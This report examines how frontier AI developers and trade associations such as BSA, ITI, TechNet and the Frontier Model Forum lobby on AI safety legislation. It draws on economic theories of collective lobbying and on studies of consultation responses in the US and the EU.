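# Trade Associations and Individual Companies in the Making of AI Safety Rules

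## Who speaks for the AI industry, and where are safety rules made?

Several governments have passed laws that require the builders of advanced AI to guard against serious harm, and more are drafting them. AI companies try to influence these laws, sometimes in their own name and often through trade associations, which member companies fund to represent them to governments. Both kinds of lobbying can affect safety provisions, meaning duties such as assessing a model's risks before release, letting outsiders evaluate it, reporting incidents and protecting the model from theft. It is unclear whether these duties end up weaker when companies lobby together or alone.

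### The speakers

Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models. The usual examples are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Microsoft and Amazon are often included. When one of these companies writes to a legislator, outsiders know whose position they are reading.

Broad technology associations have members across the sector, and most of those members don't train frontier models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), founded in 1972, lobbies in the United States, the EU and Britain, and goes to court against laws it opposes. TechNet is an American network of technology executives. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents companies that sell software to other businesses. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has 80 member companies. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) told a Senate committee on ITI's behalf that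 they range from chipmakers to "leading frontier AI labs".

The Brussels trade association DIGITALEUROPE counted 43 national associations and 120 companies among its members in February, in a statement objecting to its portrayal as mainly a voice for Big Tech (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026). A company can therefore reach it directly or through a national association.

General business federations are broader still. The US Chamber of Commerce includes AI developers as well as banks, retailers and manufacturers, many of which buy AI but don't build it. Google's *2023 Environmental Report* (2023) lists the Chamber and the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, among the company's memberships. Local groups are much narrower. Tech:NYC, for example, represents technology companies in New York and takes positions on the state's bills.

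The Frontier Model Forum is the main industry body solely for frontier AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies fund the Forum and sit on its board. Entry depends on safety as well as size, and the Forum's *Membership* page requires applicants to show that they have review processes that can delay or suspend a model's release. The Forum is small, with revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

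The Frontier Model Forum says on its *Our mission* page that it "does not engage in lobbying", but it has sent written comments to American agencies and testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who wrote a book on lobbying, says that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. American disclosure law uses a narrower definition that exempts public testimony and comments on the record, so the Forum's statement can be legally correct, though it may surprise a layperson.

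### Who belongs to what

Some associations publish full membership lists, while others name only some members. BSA (2026) listed all its members under a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee. TechNet's *Member Announcements* record new members, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* names only the companies with board seats. The best evidence of ITI's membership comes from the press. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) named Google and Amazon as members in January, and Curi's *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was a member and that Anthropic was leaving. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, describes TechNet as representing Google and CCIA as affiliated with Meta.

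In the table below, a dash in the third column means that the sources name some of the members and not all of them.

| Body | Frontier developers inside | Frontier developers outside | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI | Frontier Model Forum, December 2025 |
| BSA | Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | BSA, July 2026 |
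| ITI | Amazon, Google, OpenAI | Anthropic (left September 2026) | Technology Magazine, January 2026; Curi, September 2026 |
| TechNet | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | – | TechNet, undated; Future of Life Institute for Google |
| CCIA | Amazon, Google, Meta | – | CCIA, undated; Future of Life Institute for Meta |

A table like this goes out of date quickly. A June 2026 BSA submission to European data protection authorities lists Akamai and Cloudflare as members, but the July letter lists neither.

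A trade association's membership also does not reliably show which companies support its positions. The Future of Life Institute records that TechNet opposed SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency for frontier developers. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Tech:NYC, CCIA and the AI Alliance opposed New York's RAISE Act, another frontier safety bill, and the Institute treats this as opposition by Meta. That may well be right, but Meta's affiliation with these groups is not enough to establish it.

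Trade associations set their positions in different ways. DIGITALEUROPE's *Our membership* page describes building consensus among members. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, two American groups that large technology companies fund, told Pluribus News that members have no vote on the groups' positions. Meta says on its website that it does not always agree with the organisations it joins.

In early September 2026 ITI sent Congress a letter asking it to strip three bills on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment from the annual defence bill. Anthropic, which supported all three, quit the association. An ITI spokesperson told Curi that the letter reflected a "broad consensus position" of the membership, so consensus evidently did not require every member's agreement. Three months earlier Flynn had criticised one of the bills, the Chip Security Act, in testimony that also presented ITI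 as the representative of frontier labs. A senator at that hearing could not tell from the testimony which labs agreed. Attributability, the ease with which outsiders can trace a position to a particular company, was close to nil until Anthropic left.

### Where the rules are made

In a consultation, a public body publishes questions or a draft and invites written replies by a deadline. Anyone may reply, and the replies usually become public, but officials need not follow any of them. Consultations are the most open of the four venues and the easiest to study, because companies and associations respond to the same questions or draft.

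Participation in drafting codes of practice is more restricted. In the EU, a code is a voluntary document that model providers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. Under the Act, the European Commission's AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to help draw up the code, while industry groups, civil society organisations and academics may "support the process". A frontier developer therefore has a stronger claim to take part in the drafting than the trade association it belongs to.

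Technical standards turn a general duty, such as managing risk, into steps that an engineer can follow. Expert committees write them, and many of the members work for companies. In the EU, committees of European standards organisations write harmonised standards, and a company that follows these is presumed to comply with the law. The members of those organisations are national standards bodies, so a company normally takes part through one of these bodies. The United States has a looser arrangement. NIST, the federal standards agency, lists Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in its AI consortium alongside universities, the model evaluator METR and at least one trade association, the National Retail Federation. Chinese developers also take part directly. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard on the security of generative AI, and Alibaba helped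 draft a binding one on labelling AI-made content.

Only elected members can amend and pass legislation. Everyone else can try to influence those members by testifying when a committee invites them, sending letters or meeting staff. An association with a permanent policy team can do this in many places at once. BSA's filings for May 2026 include letters on two California bills and one in Colorado, and in April it joined an industry appeal on the EU's plan to amend its AI rules. Companies and associations also back the same proposals. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 entries for a plan to lighten federal regulation of AI. Meta and Microsoft are on it in their own names, along with ITI, TechNet, NetChoice and the US Chamber of Commerce.

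### Telling a weaker rule from a stronger one

Dilution is a change from an earlier text that makes a safety provision weaker, and strengthening is the opposite. This report compares versions of a provision by its scope (which companies, models and harms it covers), how binding the duty is, outside checking, timing and penalties.

Take an invented clause. The first draft reads:

> A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations must have an independent evaluator assess the model for catastrophic risk before release. The developer must also report any serious incident to the regulator within 72 hours. A breach carries a fine of up to $1 million.

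After amendment it reads:

> A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must take reasonable steps to assess catastrophic risk before releasing it. The developer must report any serious incident to the regulator within 15 days. A breach carries a fine of up to $5 million.

| Test | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Dilution |
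| Force of the duty | Must obtain an assessment | Must take reasonable steps to assess | Dilution |
| Outside checking | Independent evaluator | No outside evaluator | Dilution |
| Timing | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days | Dilution |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million | Up to $5 million | Strengthening |

The tests interact, so a four-to-one count is not enough to judge the bill. The larger fine looks tough, but it now enforces a duty that a developer might satisfy with an internal memo. In another bill, a single change, such as removing the independent evaluator, could outweigh improvements on the other four tests.

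A change can also be "dilution" without being unwise. Training computation is a rough proxy for how capable a model is, and a tenfold higher threshold might release only harmless models from the duty. BSA made a similar argument in its July 2026 letter, which asked for a high computing threshold together with a test of capabilities, so that a law would not catch "less advanced and lower-risk models". If BSA is right about those models, raising the threshold narrows the law's scope but does the public little harm.

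The same letter shows why the tests need a baseline. BSA wanted any duty to report incidents to be narrow and to allow "sufficient time" to report. It gave the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as an example of what the duty might cover. These requests concerned scope and timing, but they did not refer to a particular draft, so nothing had yet been diluted. BSA also asked for preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. That request should be compared with the state laws that would be displaced, because a federal bill can grow stronger from draft to draft and still leave the country with weaker rules than some states had before.

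### Did the lobbying do it?

Suppose an association asks in March for a deadline of 15 days instead of 72 hours, and the April draft allows 15 days. The association may have caused the change, but the drafters may already have found 72 hours unworkable, or hospitals and universities may have asked for the same thing. The association might even have heard that the change was coming and asked for it to claim the credit. The effect of lobbying that produces no visible change is just as hard to judge, because the lobbying may have stopped a stricter amendment that nobody published.

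If an unusual phrase from a company's submission appears in the law, that is a good sign of influence, but a much weaker one if both took the phrase from an older statute. Dated drafts can rule out a letter as the cause of a change made before it was sent, though an earlier private meeting might still explain the change. Officials sometimes give their reasons in explanatory notes or in emails released later. These reasons are useful evidence but deserve some suspicion, because few officials want to write that they gave in to pressure.

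An association's influence is easiest to separate from a company's when the association and one of its members take opposite sides, as TechNet and Anthropic did over SB 53, or when only one of them lobbies on a provision. When Meta, Microsoft and four associations representing technology companies or business at large all back the same plan, its success doesn't show which of them mattered. Even the more informative cases prove little individually, since a governor or committee chair may have had their own reasons.

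All these methods miss some influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, because most information about industry influence is not public. Experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers consider a problem, in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Agenda-setting happens before a first draft exists, so there is no earlier text to compare with the later one. However, the researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the accounts come from people watching the companies from outside.

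### Regulatory capture

Critics of lobbying often speak of regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A developer that improves a rule by explaining its technology to a regulator has influenced the regulator without capturing it, and a bad law that legislators wrote with no help from industry isn't capture either. Because both conditions must be met, capture is much harder to show than dilution, which can be shown by comparing two dated texts.

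Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would secure weak rules or none. This is the reverse of the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, in which established companies want strict regulation because it keeps new rivals out. Most of the experts also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy, though the interviews took place before California or New York had a frontier safety law.

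Stigler's version is still current. In October 2026, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, which would let them slow development together. The companies asked for room to be more cautious, but the administration saw an attempt to shut out competitors. Settling who is right would require an agreed idea of the public interest, and the experts in the 2024 interviews named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

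## Why do companies lobby alone or together, and how should that affect the rules?

A company that lobbies through a trade association pays dues and gives up some control over what officials hear. In return, it shares the cost of lobbying and can keep its name out of the debate. Researchers have explained the choice in several ways, and their explanations suggest different effects on safety rules. Their evidence comes from tariffs, climate policy, banking and general business regulation, not from AI lobbying, so these predictions still need testing there.

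### Free riders and reluctant members

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why firms struggle to lobby together. A favourable law benefits every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to obtain it, so each firm would rather let the others pay. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and would be worth $5 million to an industry of 100 equal firms. A firm that paid for the campaign alone would spend $1 million to get $50,000. Olson therefore expected large groups to lobby too little, unless their associations also offered something that only members could have, such as insurance or consulting. The problem is smaller when one member is very large. A firm that would receive 40 per cent of the benefit, or $2 million, would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign and the small firms paid nothing.

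Other scholars think that firms also join associations for political reasons. Toenshoff (2025), in *Collective irresponsibility*, expects most associations to contain both small firms that want the services and leave the politics to others, and large firms that join to shape the association's position. Either way, free riding affects how much lobbying happens but not its direction, so it would weaken a campaign for a strict safety rule as readily as a campaign against one.

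Predicting strictness requires knowing whom the association must satisfy. *Business Collective Action* (Buchanan, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 99 empirical studies published between 1981 and 2023. It calls collective action "representative" when it has to suit all the firms involved, and "controlled" when a few large firms or the association's own staff steer it. Representative groups mostly defended existing arrangements. The more firms a group had to satisfy, the closer it came to the lowest common denominator, the position that even the member least willing to accept regulation can support.

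Controlled groups had more room to push for change. In one of the reviewed studies, a Dutch travel association pressed for sustainable tourism against the wishes of many of its members. It could do this because tour operators needed its label to sell holidays. But control also lets the powerful shut others out. Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's elite banks ran the city's clearing house and denied trust companies its mutual insurance. A crisis that started outside the clearing house then spread to its member banks.

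The lowest-common-denominator argument is easy to misapply, because much of the evidence for it concerns voluntary industry codes, which a reluctant firm can refuse to sign. In lobbying, the need for general agreement can also weaken opposition. Toenshoff points out that an association with strong members on both sides may be unable to take a firm position. A divided association might then do less damage to a safety bill than its most hostile member would do alone.

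### What one company can win for itself

A company has more reason to lobby alone when it can win something that its competitors won't share. Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, studied this in American trade policy. Federal law requires lobbyists to report who paid them, how much and on which issues. Bombardini and Trebbi took the reports for 1999 to 2001, matched almost all of the 3,466 clients to industries, and calculated the shares of each industry's spending on trade lobbying that came from individual firms and from associations.

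In most industries, either individual firms or associations did nearly all the lobbying. Individual firms did more than nine-tenths of it in roughly 40 to 55 per cent of industries, depending on the sample, and associations did more than nine-tenths in another 15 to 20 per cent. Firms lobbied alone more often in concentrated industries, where the four largest producers made more of the output, and in industries whose products buyers could not easily swap for one another. The share of individual lobbying was about 4 to 6 percentage points higher for distinctive products than for easily swapped ones. This effect is modest, but its direction is hard to reconcile with Olson's argument, which suggests that competitive industries with many firms should find it hardest to organise.

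Bombardini and Trebbi explain the pattern with a model of two domestic firms. Each faces a foreign rival that makes an identical product. A firm can lobby alone for a tariff *t* on its own product, or both firms can form an association and lobby for a common tariff *T*. If production costs *c*, the domestic firm can charge

*p* = *c* + *T* + *t*

before its foreign rival undercuts it. Free riding is still present, because a dollar that one firm gives the association also raises the other's price, so both give too little. Lobbying alone avoids this but has its own drawback. A tariff on one product raises only that product's price, and if the two domestic products are close substitutes, customers move to the other firm. Past a certain degree of similarity, both firms do better by raising all prices together, even with the free riding.

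In safety law, the nearest equivalent to a tariff on a single company's product is a clause that suits one company, such as a threshold just above the size of its largest model or a testing duty that matches what it already does. By this reasoning, companies would lobby alone over such clauses and together over whether to have a law at all. For frontier AI as a whole, the prediction from this model of lobbying is unclear. The industry is concentrated, which favours lobbying alone, but customers can switch easily between chatbots, which makes the products close substitutes and favours lobbying together. The model also leaves open whether a company lobbying alone would want a stricter or looser clause.

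### Who runs the association?

When companies lobby together, some may have more influence than others. Barnett's 2013 study of 148 major trade associations found that they spent more when the profits of the four largest firms in their industries fell, while overall industry profits made no difference. Buchanan and colleagues cite this as a sign that associations serve dominant firms. The evidence is suggestive, but the amount an association spends doesn't show which positions it took, and a threatened regulation might both cut the largest firms' profits and alarm the other members.

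In the Northwestern University working paper *Who Governs the Business Association?*, Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026) distinguish oligarchical associations, which a small fraction of members dominate, from plural ones, where members share control more widely. They asked the American tax authority for the governing documents of 328 randomly chosen associations and received 112 sets. About two-thirds of these associations gave all regular members an equal vote, and another 9 per cent put every member on the board. Ten per cent allotted votes by members' size or payments, and 6 per cent gave no vote to members outside the board. The missing documents were probably not missing at random, so these percentages may not hold for associations in general.

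Dues and board seats are less evenly distributed than votes. Of about 1,000 associations with usable data on dues, 87 per cent charged some members more than others. The publicly traded firms with board seats held more than eight times the assets of other firms in the same industry, and were 25 percentage points more likely to lobby on their own. An equal vote may therefore matter less than it seems to if the same large firms always fill the board.

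Egerod and colleagues compared associations before and after a firm that lobbies joined the board, using associations without such a firm to estimate what would otherwise have happened. Associations became more likely to lobby after the firm joined, and the increase was concentrated where the firm was large and where the same firms tended to stay on the board for years. Steeply unequal dues made no clear difference in the main analysis, which counts against the idea that whoever pays most decides. But the study measured only whether an association lobbied the federal government at all, so one that started lobbying for an outside audit would count the same as one that started lobbying against it.

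Large members can also change who belongs to an association, which can shift its position even if no company changes its views. In December 2017 the board of the Financial Services Roundtable, an American lobby for big financial firms, restricted membership to banks with at least $25 billion in assets, plus Visa and Mastercard. Thirty-seven firms lost their membership, including the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive was about to become the association's chairman.

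### Keeping a company's name off an unpopular position

In 2020 the EU was debating stricter limits on exhaust fumes. Volkswagen opposed them through two car industry associations and took no public position of its own. Bosch, which makes car parts, had similar complaints and made them in its own name. Christina Toenshoff, a political scientist at Leiden University, argues that reputation explains the difference. Volkswagen sells to the public and had already been through an emissions scandal, whereas Bosch sells its parts to manufacturers. A year later, when the EU considered phasing out combustion engines, Volkswagen lobbied under its own name for strict carbon targets. It had ambitious plans for electric cars, and this time its position was popular.

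Toenshoff first tested the argument on scores from InfluenceMap, a non-profit that grades the climate lobbying of more than 450 large companies and their associations. When a company and its associations both took positions on the same topic, companies that sold to consumers were greener than their associations 72 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for other companies.

Members' silence varied more sharply with their association's position. When an association strongly opposed climate policy, its consumer-facing members said nothing in about a third of cases. When it strongly supported climate policy, they said nothing in about 4 per cent. For companies that don't sell to consumers, the figures were 26 and 10.5 per cent. These are correlations, and the scores do not show whether a company and its association were lobbying on the same bill.

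A survey experiment then tested whether consumers react as the theory requires. About 3,600 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Italy read about climate policy and air travel, and then each group read something different about lobbying. People who read that one airline had lobbied against climate policy became 28 percentage points more likely to choose its greener competitor. People who read that an airline association had done the same did not switch between the airlines. They found both airlines less attractive, but not enough to take the train instead. The choices were hypothetical, and people made them right after reading about the lobbying, so real customers would probably react much less.

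Companies may decide whether to lobby alone or through an association partly by how easily the position could be traced to them. If the public favours AI safety rules, companies will tend to support them by name and oppose them through associations. The opposition to California's SB 53 by TechNet, whose members include Google, is the sort of case to check for this pattern. If a particular rule is unpopular, companies have the opposite incentive.

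An association can weaken a rule even if it asks for nothing more extreme than its members privately want. Bosch would have lobbied against the exhaust limits with or without an association. But a company like Volkswagen may say nothing if it can't hide in a group, and then the association adds opposition that officials would not otherwise have heard.

### When large companies want strict rules

When the US Congress debated a bill to give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, the loudest supporter in the industry was Philip Morris, its biggest company. The smaller companies R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026) argues that this is a general pattern.

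Their explanation is based on fixed costs, which a company pays whatever its size. A $500,000 compliance bill can put a company with $2 million in revenue out of business but barely affects a very large one. A rule that imposes such a cost reduces every firm's profit, but it also drives out the weakest firms, and the survivors divide their customers. A large firm can gain more from those customers than it loses by complying. In their model, a cost that rises with each unit sold, such as a tax on cigarettes, does not benefit large firms in this way, and firms of every size resist it.

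Macedoni and Weinberger trained a machine-learning classifier to label American lobbying reports as for or against stricter rules, and applied it to more than 20,000 of them. A firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than one at the 25th. The link between size and support was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mainly fixed. Firms with heavy debts and equipment that was hard to repurpose tended to oppose regulation, whatever their size.

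These numbers may be misleading. In the 2024 version, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) hand-sorted about 3,000 reports and found 1,434 in favour of stricter rules and 387 opposed. The classifier then labelled some 33,000 reports as supportive and only about 1,100 as opposed. American companies are unlikely to favour stricter regulation by thirty to one. More plausibly, they report the positions they are happy for others to see and leave the rest to their associations, whose filings were not in the sample. If large firms do this more than small ones, part of the apparent effect of size is an effect of reputation. The link with size held when the economists took account of companies' scores for environmental and social conduct, but those scores do not measure how much opposition a company has moved into its associations.

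How well the theory applies to AI depends on the clause. An outside evaluation costs roughly the same for a model with ten thousand users as for one with a hundred million, so a dominant developer might welcome a law that requires every developer to get one. But a law that exempts everyone below a high computing threshold can't do much harm to small competitors. A large developer that supports such a law needs another motive, though the law could still burden a mid-sized rival just above the threshold.

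Under the theory, a large company also has a reason to lobby alone for stricter rules, since an association's smaller members would probably resist them. Macedoni and Weinberger warn that lobbying by large firms could produce stricter standards than a government concerned only with consumers would choose.

### Five firms and one rule

The way a group decides can greatly affect the position it takes, as an invented example shows. Firms A to E want a possible safety rule to have a strictness of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 respectively, where 0 means no rule. None will endorse a rule stricter than it prefers. A, B and C each pay 10 per cent of their association's dues, D pays 30 per cent and E pays 40 per cent.

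| How the group decides | Position |
|---|---|
| All five must agree | 1 |
| Median, one vote per firm | 4 |
| Median, votes in proportion to dues | 3 |
| A, B and C form their own club, and all three must agree | 4 |

If all five must agree, E's preference becomes the group's position. If each member has one vote, the group adopts the preference of C, the middle member, and D and E must accept a position they would not endorse themselves. If votes are proportional to dues, E has 40 per cent and D has 30, so the median vote is D's and the group's position is 3. Toenshoff treats an association's position as an average of its members' preferences, weighted by the effort each puts into persuading the group. If effort were proportional to dues, that average would also be 3.

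The small club reaches 4 because its least willing member is C, not because it is small. If E replaced C, it would be back at 1. So a frontier-only body such as the Frontier Model Forum could be stricter than a broad association or just as cautious as one, depending on its most reluctant member.

Now suppose the firms expect a large state to adopt a rule at level 7, and Congress could replace it with a national rule at 4. If each firm prefers whichever rule is closer to its own ideal, A still prefers 7 and the other four prefer 4, even though D and E would not have endorsed a rule at 4 when the alternative was no rule. Those four now have reason to support preemption, and they can truthfully say they are asking for federal regulation, even though it is weaker than the state's rule. If the association needs unanimity, it can't join them, because A would object.

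The example also shows how a seemingly fair comparison between companies' public positions and an association's can mislead. Suppose A, B and C publish their positions, while D and E worry about their reputations and speak only through an association that requires unanimous agreement. The three public positions average 5.7, and the association's is 1. An observer would conclude that lobbying together had made the industry much less willing to accept regulation, although no firm had changed its view.

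Real bills cover several issues, so companies' positions don't always fit on a single scale. B might want outside evaluation but no fines, and D the reverse, so the two could trade support and end up with a package that neither would have proposed.

### Telling the explanations apart

A company that stays quiet while its association speaks could be free riding to save money or protecting its reputation. If it is free riding, it should stay quiet whether or not the association's position is popular, and small firms should do this most. If it is protecting its reputation, the quiet companies should include large ones with well-known brands, and they should speak up when the association takes a popular position. Testing this requires data on the positions that companies and their associations took on the same bill. Kim (2025) released a dataset of interest groups' positions on bills in Congress,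 which could help with the general question, but it ends with the Congress that sat until January 2023, before the recent bills on frontier AI.

Companies may also support strict rules for more than one reason. A large developer that hopes to burden competitors should oppose exemptions for small ones and favour duties with high fixed costs. If it backs the exemptions, or accepts costs that fall mainly on itself, a wish to raise rivals' costs explains little of its support. The timing of lobbying for preemption also helps show the motive. Companies that want a national rule mainly to escape a stricter state one should press for it when the state bill advances and lose interest when that bill fails.

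Changes in membership offer the best chance to see how an association decides. If firm A, the strictest of the five, resigns, an association that needs unanimity stays at 1. One that follows the median, with one vote per firm, moves from 4 to 3.5, halfway between the two middle firms. One that averages its members' positions, weighted by dues, drops from 3 to about 2.4. Anthropic's departure from ITI over chip exports is a real example. If ITI's position on export controls stays the same, Anthropic probably had little influence over it as a member. If ITI's opposition grows stronger, Anthropic may have been moderating it, unless the bills changed in the meantime.

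## What do consultation responses show about companies and associations?

Companies and trade associations often answer the same government consultations, so their requests should be easier to compare than most lobbying. But researchers have mostly measured other things about the answers, such as how many sources they cite or how much concern about AI they express. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on AI submitted to American federal agencies. In comments of equal length, associations cited considerably more sources than companies, and the difference was greatest for legal sources.

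### Who cites what

Tran and colleagues gathered comments from 40 dockets, the files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. They chose dockets that were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report, whether or not the dockets concerned safety. They started with 13,698 comments and discarded the roughly three-quarters that were under two pages long, along with copies from mass campaigns. They used a language model to find the citations in the rest, and sorted the commenters into six types: companies, trade associations and coalitions, civil society organisations, universities, government bodies and individuals.

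Longer comments contain more citations, so a simple count would favour whoever writes at length. The researchers therefore used a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely, to estimate how many citations each type of commenter would include at a given length. The regression also allowed for the habits of particular organisations and for differences between dockets. It gave an estimate of about four citations for a company's comment of typical length and 1.67 times as many, or nearly seven, for an association's comment of the same length.

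| Type of source | Associations' citations as a multiple of companies' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 |
| Laws, regulations and court cases | 3.33 | 2.07 to 5.36 |
| Government documents | 2.29 | 1.52 to 3.44 |
| Websites | 1.73 | 1.17 to 2.56 |
| Research articles | 1.13 | 0.73 to 1.77 |

The interval for research articles includes 1, so there may be no difference. Universities cited research at about eight times the companies' rate. In written comments, at least, companies cited less than any other kind of organisation. This is evidence against one version of regulatory capture, in which industry overwhelms officials with technical material that nobody else can match.

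Tran and colleagues suggest that the contrast between companies and associations reflects a "division of labor". Companies' comments rely on informal sources, mostly websites, while the associations that represent them cite legal and government material. This is plausible because an association can reuse its legal research across many dockets, and one that also goes to court, as CCIA does, has a further reason to put legal arguments on the record.

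The regression compares the average company with the average association and does not link any association to its own members. Comments from TechNet and a bank would support the pattern as well as comments from TechNet and its member Google. The company category also covers businesses of every kind, and frontier developers can only be a small part of it. The same numbers could arise if associations employ more lawyers, without coordinating with their members.

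For safety rules, the bigger problem is that readers cannot tell from a citation how strict a rule the commenter wanted. An association might cite a statute to argue that existing law already covers a harm, or that Congress has authorised a tougher rule. Tran and colleagues did not code how commenters used their sources, which they name as their main limitation. Hemmerich, Klein and Berman did link sources to positions, in a study of tobacco regulation that Tran and colleagues describe. They found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest.

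### Answers to the European Commission

In 2020, while preparing the AI Act, the European Commission asked respondents to rate from 1 to 5 how important it was to have mandatory requirements on six matters, including training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) studied 505 responses from EU organisations and averaged each organisation's ratings. Business respondents, who included both companies and business associations, scored 4.18 and NGOs 4.72. On a second scale, measuring concern about AI's risks, business respondents scored 3.92 and NGOs 4.60.

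As a check, Tallberg and colleagues separated the companies from the associations. The companies were somewhat less concerned about AI, but the two groups had similar preferences on regulation. This is the most direct comparison in these studies of what companies and associations ask for. It also counts against the idea that associations settle on the lowest common denominator, since they would then be expected to want weaker rules than the average company.

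The questionnaire measured strictness crudely, though. Most answers were close to the top of the scale, which left little room for differences. A respondent can also easily agree that "clear" liability rules are important, since a company that wants less liability can want clarity too. CCIA's European arm wrote in its reply that strict liability for AI "would have a chilling effect on innovation". DIGITALEUROPE wanted the law to "avoid burdensome requirements for companies serving markets across the world". These quotations are much more informative than a rating of 4 or 5, but there are only two of them.

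The evidence also has limits. Only about a quarter of the business respondents worked in technology, and the consultation closed in June 2020, long before anyone proposed rules for frontier models. Tallberg and colleagues compared companies in general with associations in general, and a car maker and a software association can give the same answer without either having influenced the other.

Written replies contain detail that the questionnaire lacks, but there are too many to read quickly, so researchers increasingly ask language models to score them. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested how well this works. They collected 857 submissions from three rounds of the Commission's consultations between February 2020 and April 2021. For 348 of these, they had both a written text and the same respondent's questionnaire answers. A language model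 rated each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability (being able to understand why a system reached a decision).

The model's scores agreed almost perfectly across five runs, with a statistic above 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement. But they barely matched the respondents' own questionnaire answers. The correlation was 0.03 for safety and 0.18 for rights, the highest of the three. This was partly because the two methods measured different things. The model judged whether a text discussed safety risks, whereas the questionnaire asked how concerned the respondent was. A business association that spends two pages arguing that safety fears are exaggerated is discussing safety, though it may have little concern about it.

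Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then put both sets of scores on a common scale and subtracted each respondent's questionnaire score from its text score. Business associations had the largest positive gap of any group, at +1.00, while public authorities had a gap of −0.70. The researchers conclude that associations emphasize AI's risks more in their public writing than in their survey answers. They suggest that associations may want to appear responsible to several audiences at once, but they do not call the gap a measure of strategy.

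The gap may reflect low questionnaire answers. The text scores are barely correlated with those answers, so a group that gives low answers will tend to show a positive gap even if its texts express no more worry than anyone else's. Tallberg and colleagues found that business respondents did give lower answers. The Commission published the questionnaire answers on the same website as the texts, so both were public. The result for associations comes from only 38 of them. It doesn't show that associations want stricter rules than they admit, or that they secretly want weaker ones.

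### Three developers and an association answer the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan, which would set out the administration's priorities for AI. NITRD, the federal research programme that handled the responses, published 10,068 of them. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) examines 45 closely, including those from 16 big technology companies and six industry associations. The filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show how far companies can differ, and BSA's shows where an association stands among them.

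Anthropic (2025) went furthest on testing, writing that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. Carvão and colleagues describe this as support for mandatory evaluations. This slightly overstates Anthropic's position, because Anthropic made the requirement depend on evidence and wanted the government to develop the ability to gather that evidence first. To that end, it asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested models under agreements with developers, and to have NIST develop national security evaluations.

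OpenAI (2025) also proposed government testing, possibly through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, but on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that took part would get protection from some legal liability and an easier route to government contracts. According to Carvão and colleagues, BSA likewise backed voluntary ways of holding companies accountable. On how binding duties should be, Anthropic's position was therefore stricter than OpenAI's and BSA's, which were similar. Google argued that rules should match the risks of each use, giving the example that autocorrect is less dangerous than an AI system in an emergency room.

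All the proposals on reporting were weaker. Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels for developers and intelligence agencies to share information about threats. OpenAI offered to help the government "stay informed about AI risks" as part of its voluntary scheme, with strong protection for whatever companies disclosed. Google, as Carvão and colleagues quote it, supported "model cards and technical reports", which describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it, as long as nobody had to reveal trade secrets. None of these proposals would oblige a developer to report a serious incident by a deadline. BSA generally preferred voluntary measures, which wouldn't either, though by July 2026 it was advising senators on how narrow such a duty should be.

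The clearest requests were for preemption. OpenAI wanted participating companies to receive "preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Its example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed the previous year. Developers would volunteer for federal testing and in exchange be exempt from binding state rules on the same risks. Because SB 1047 had been vetoed, the exemption would mainly have covered laws that states had not yet passed, such as California's SB 53.

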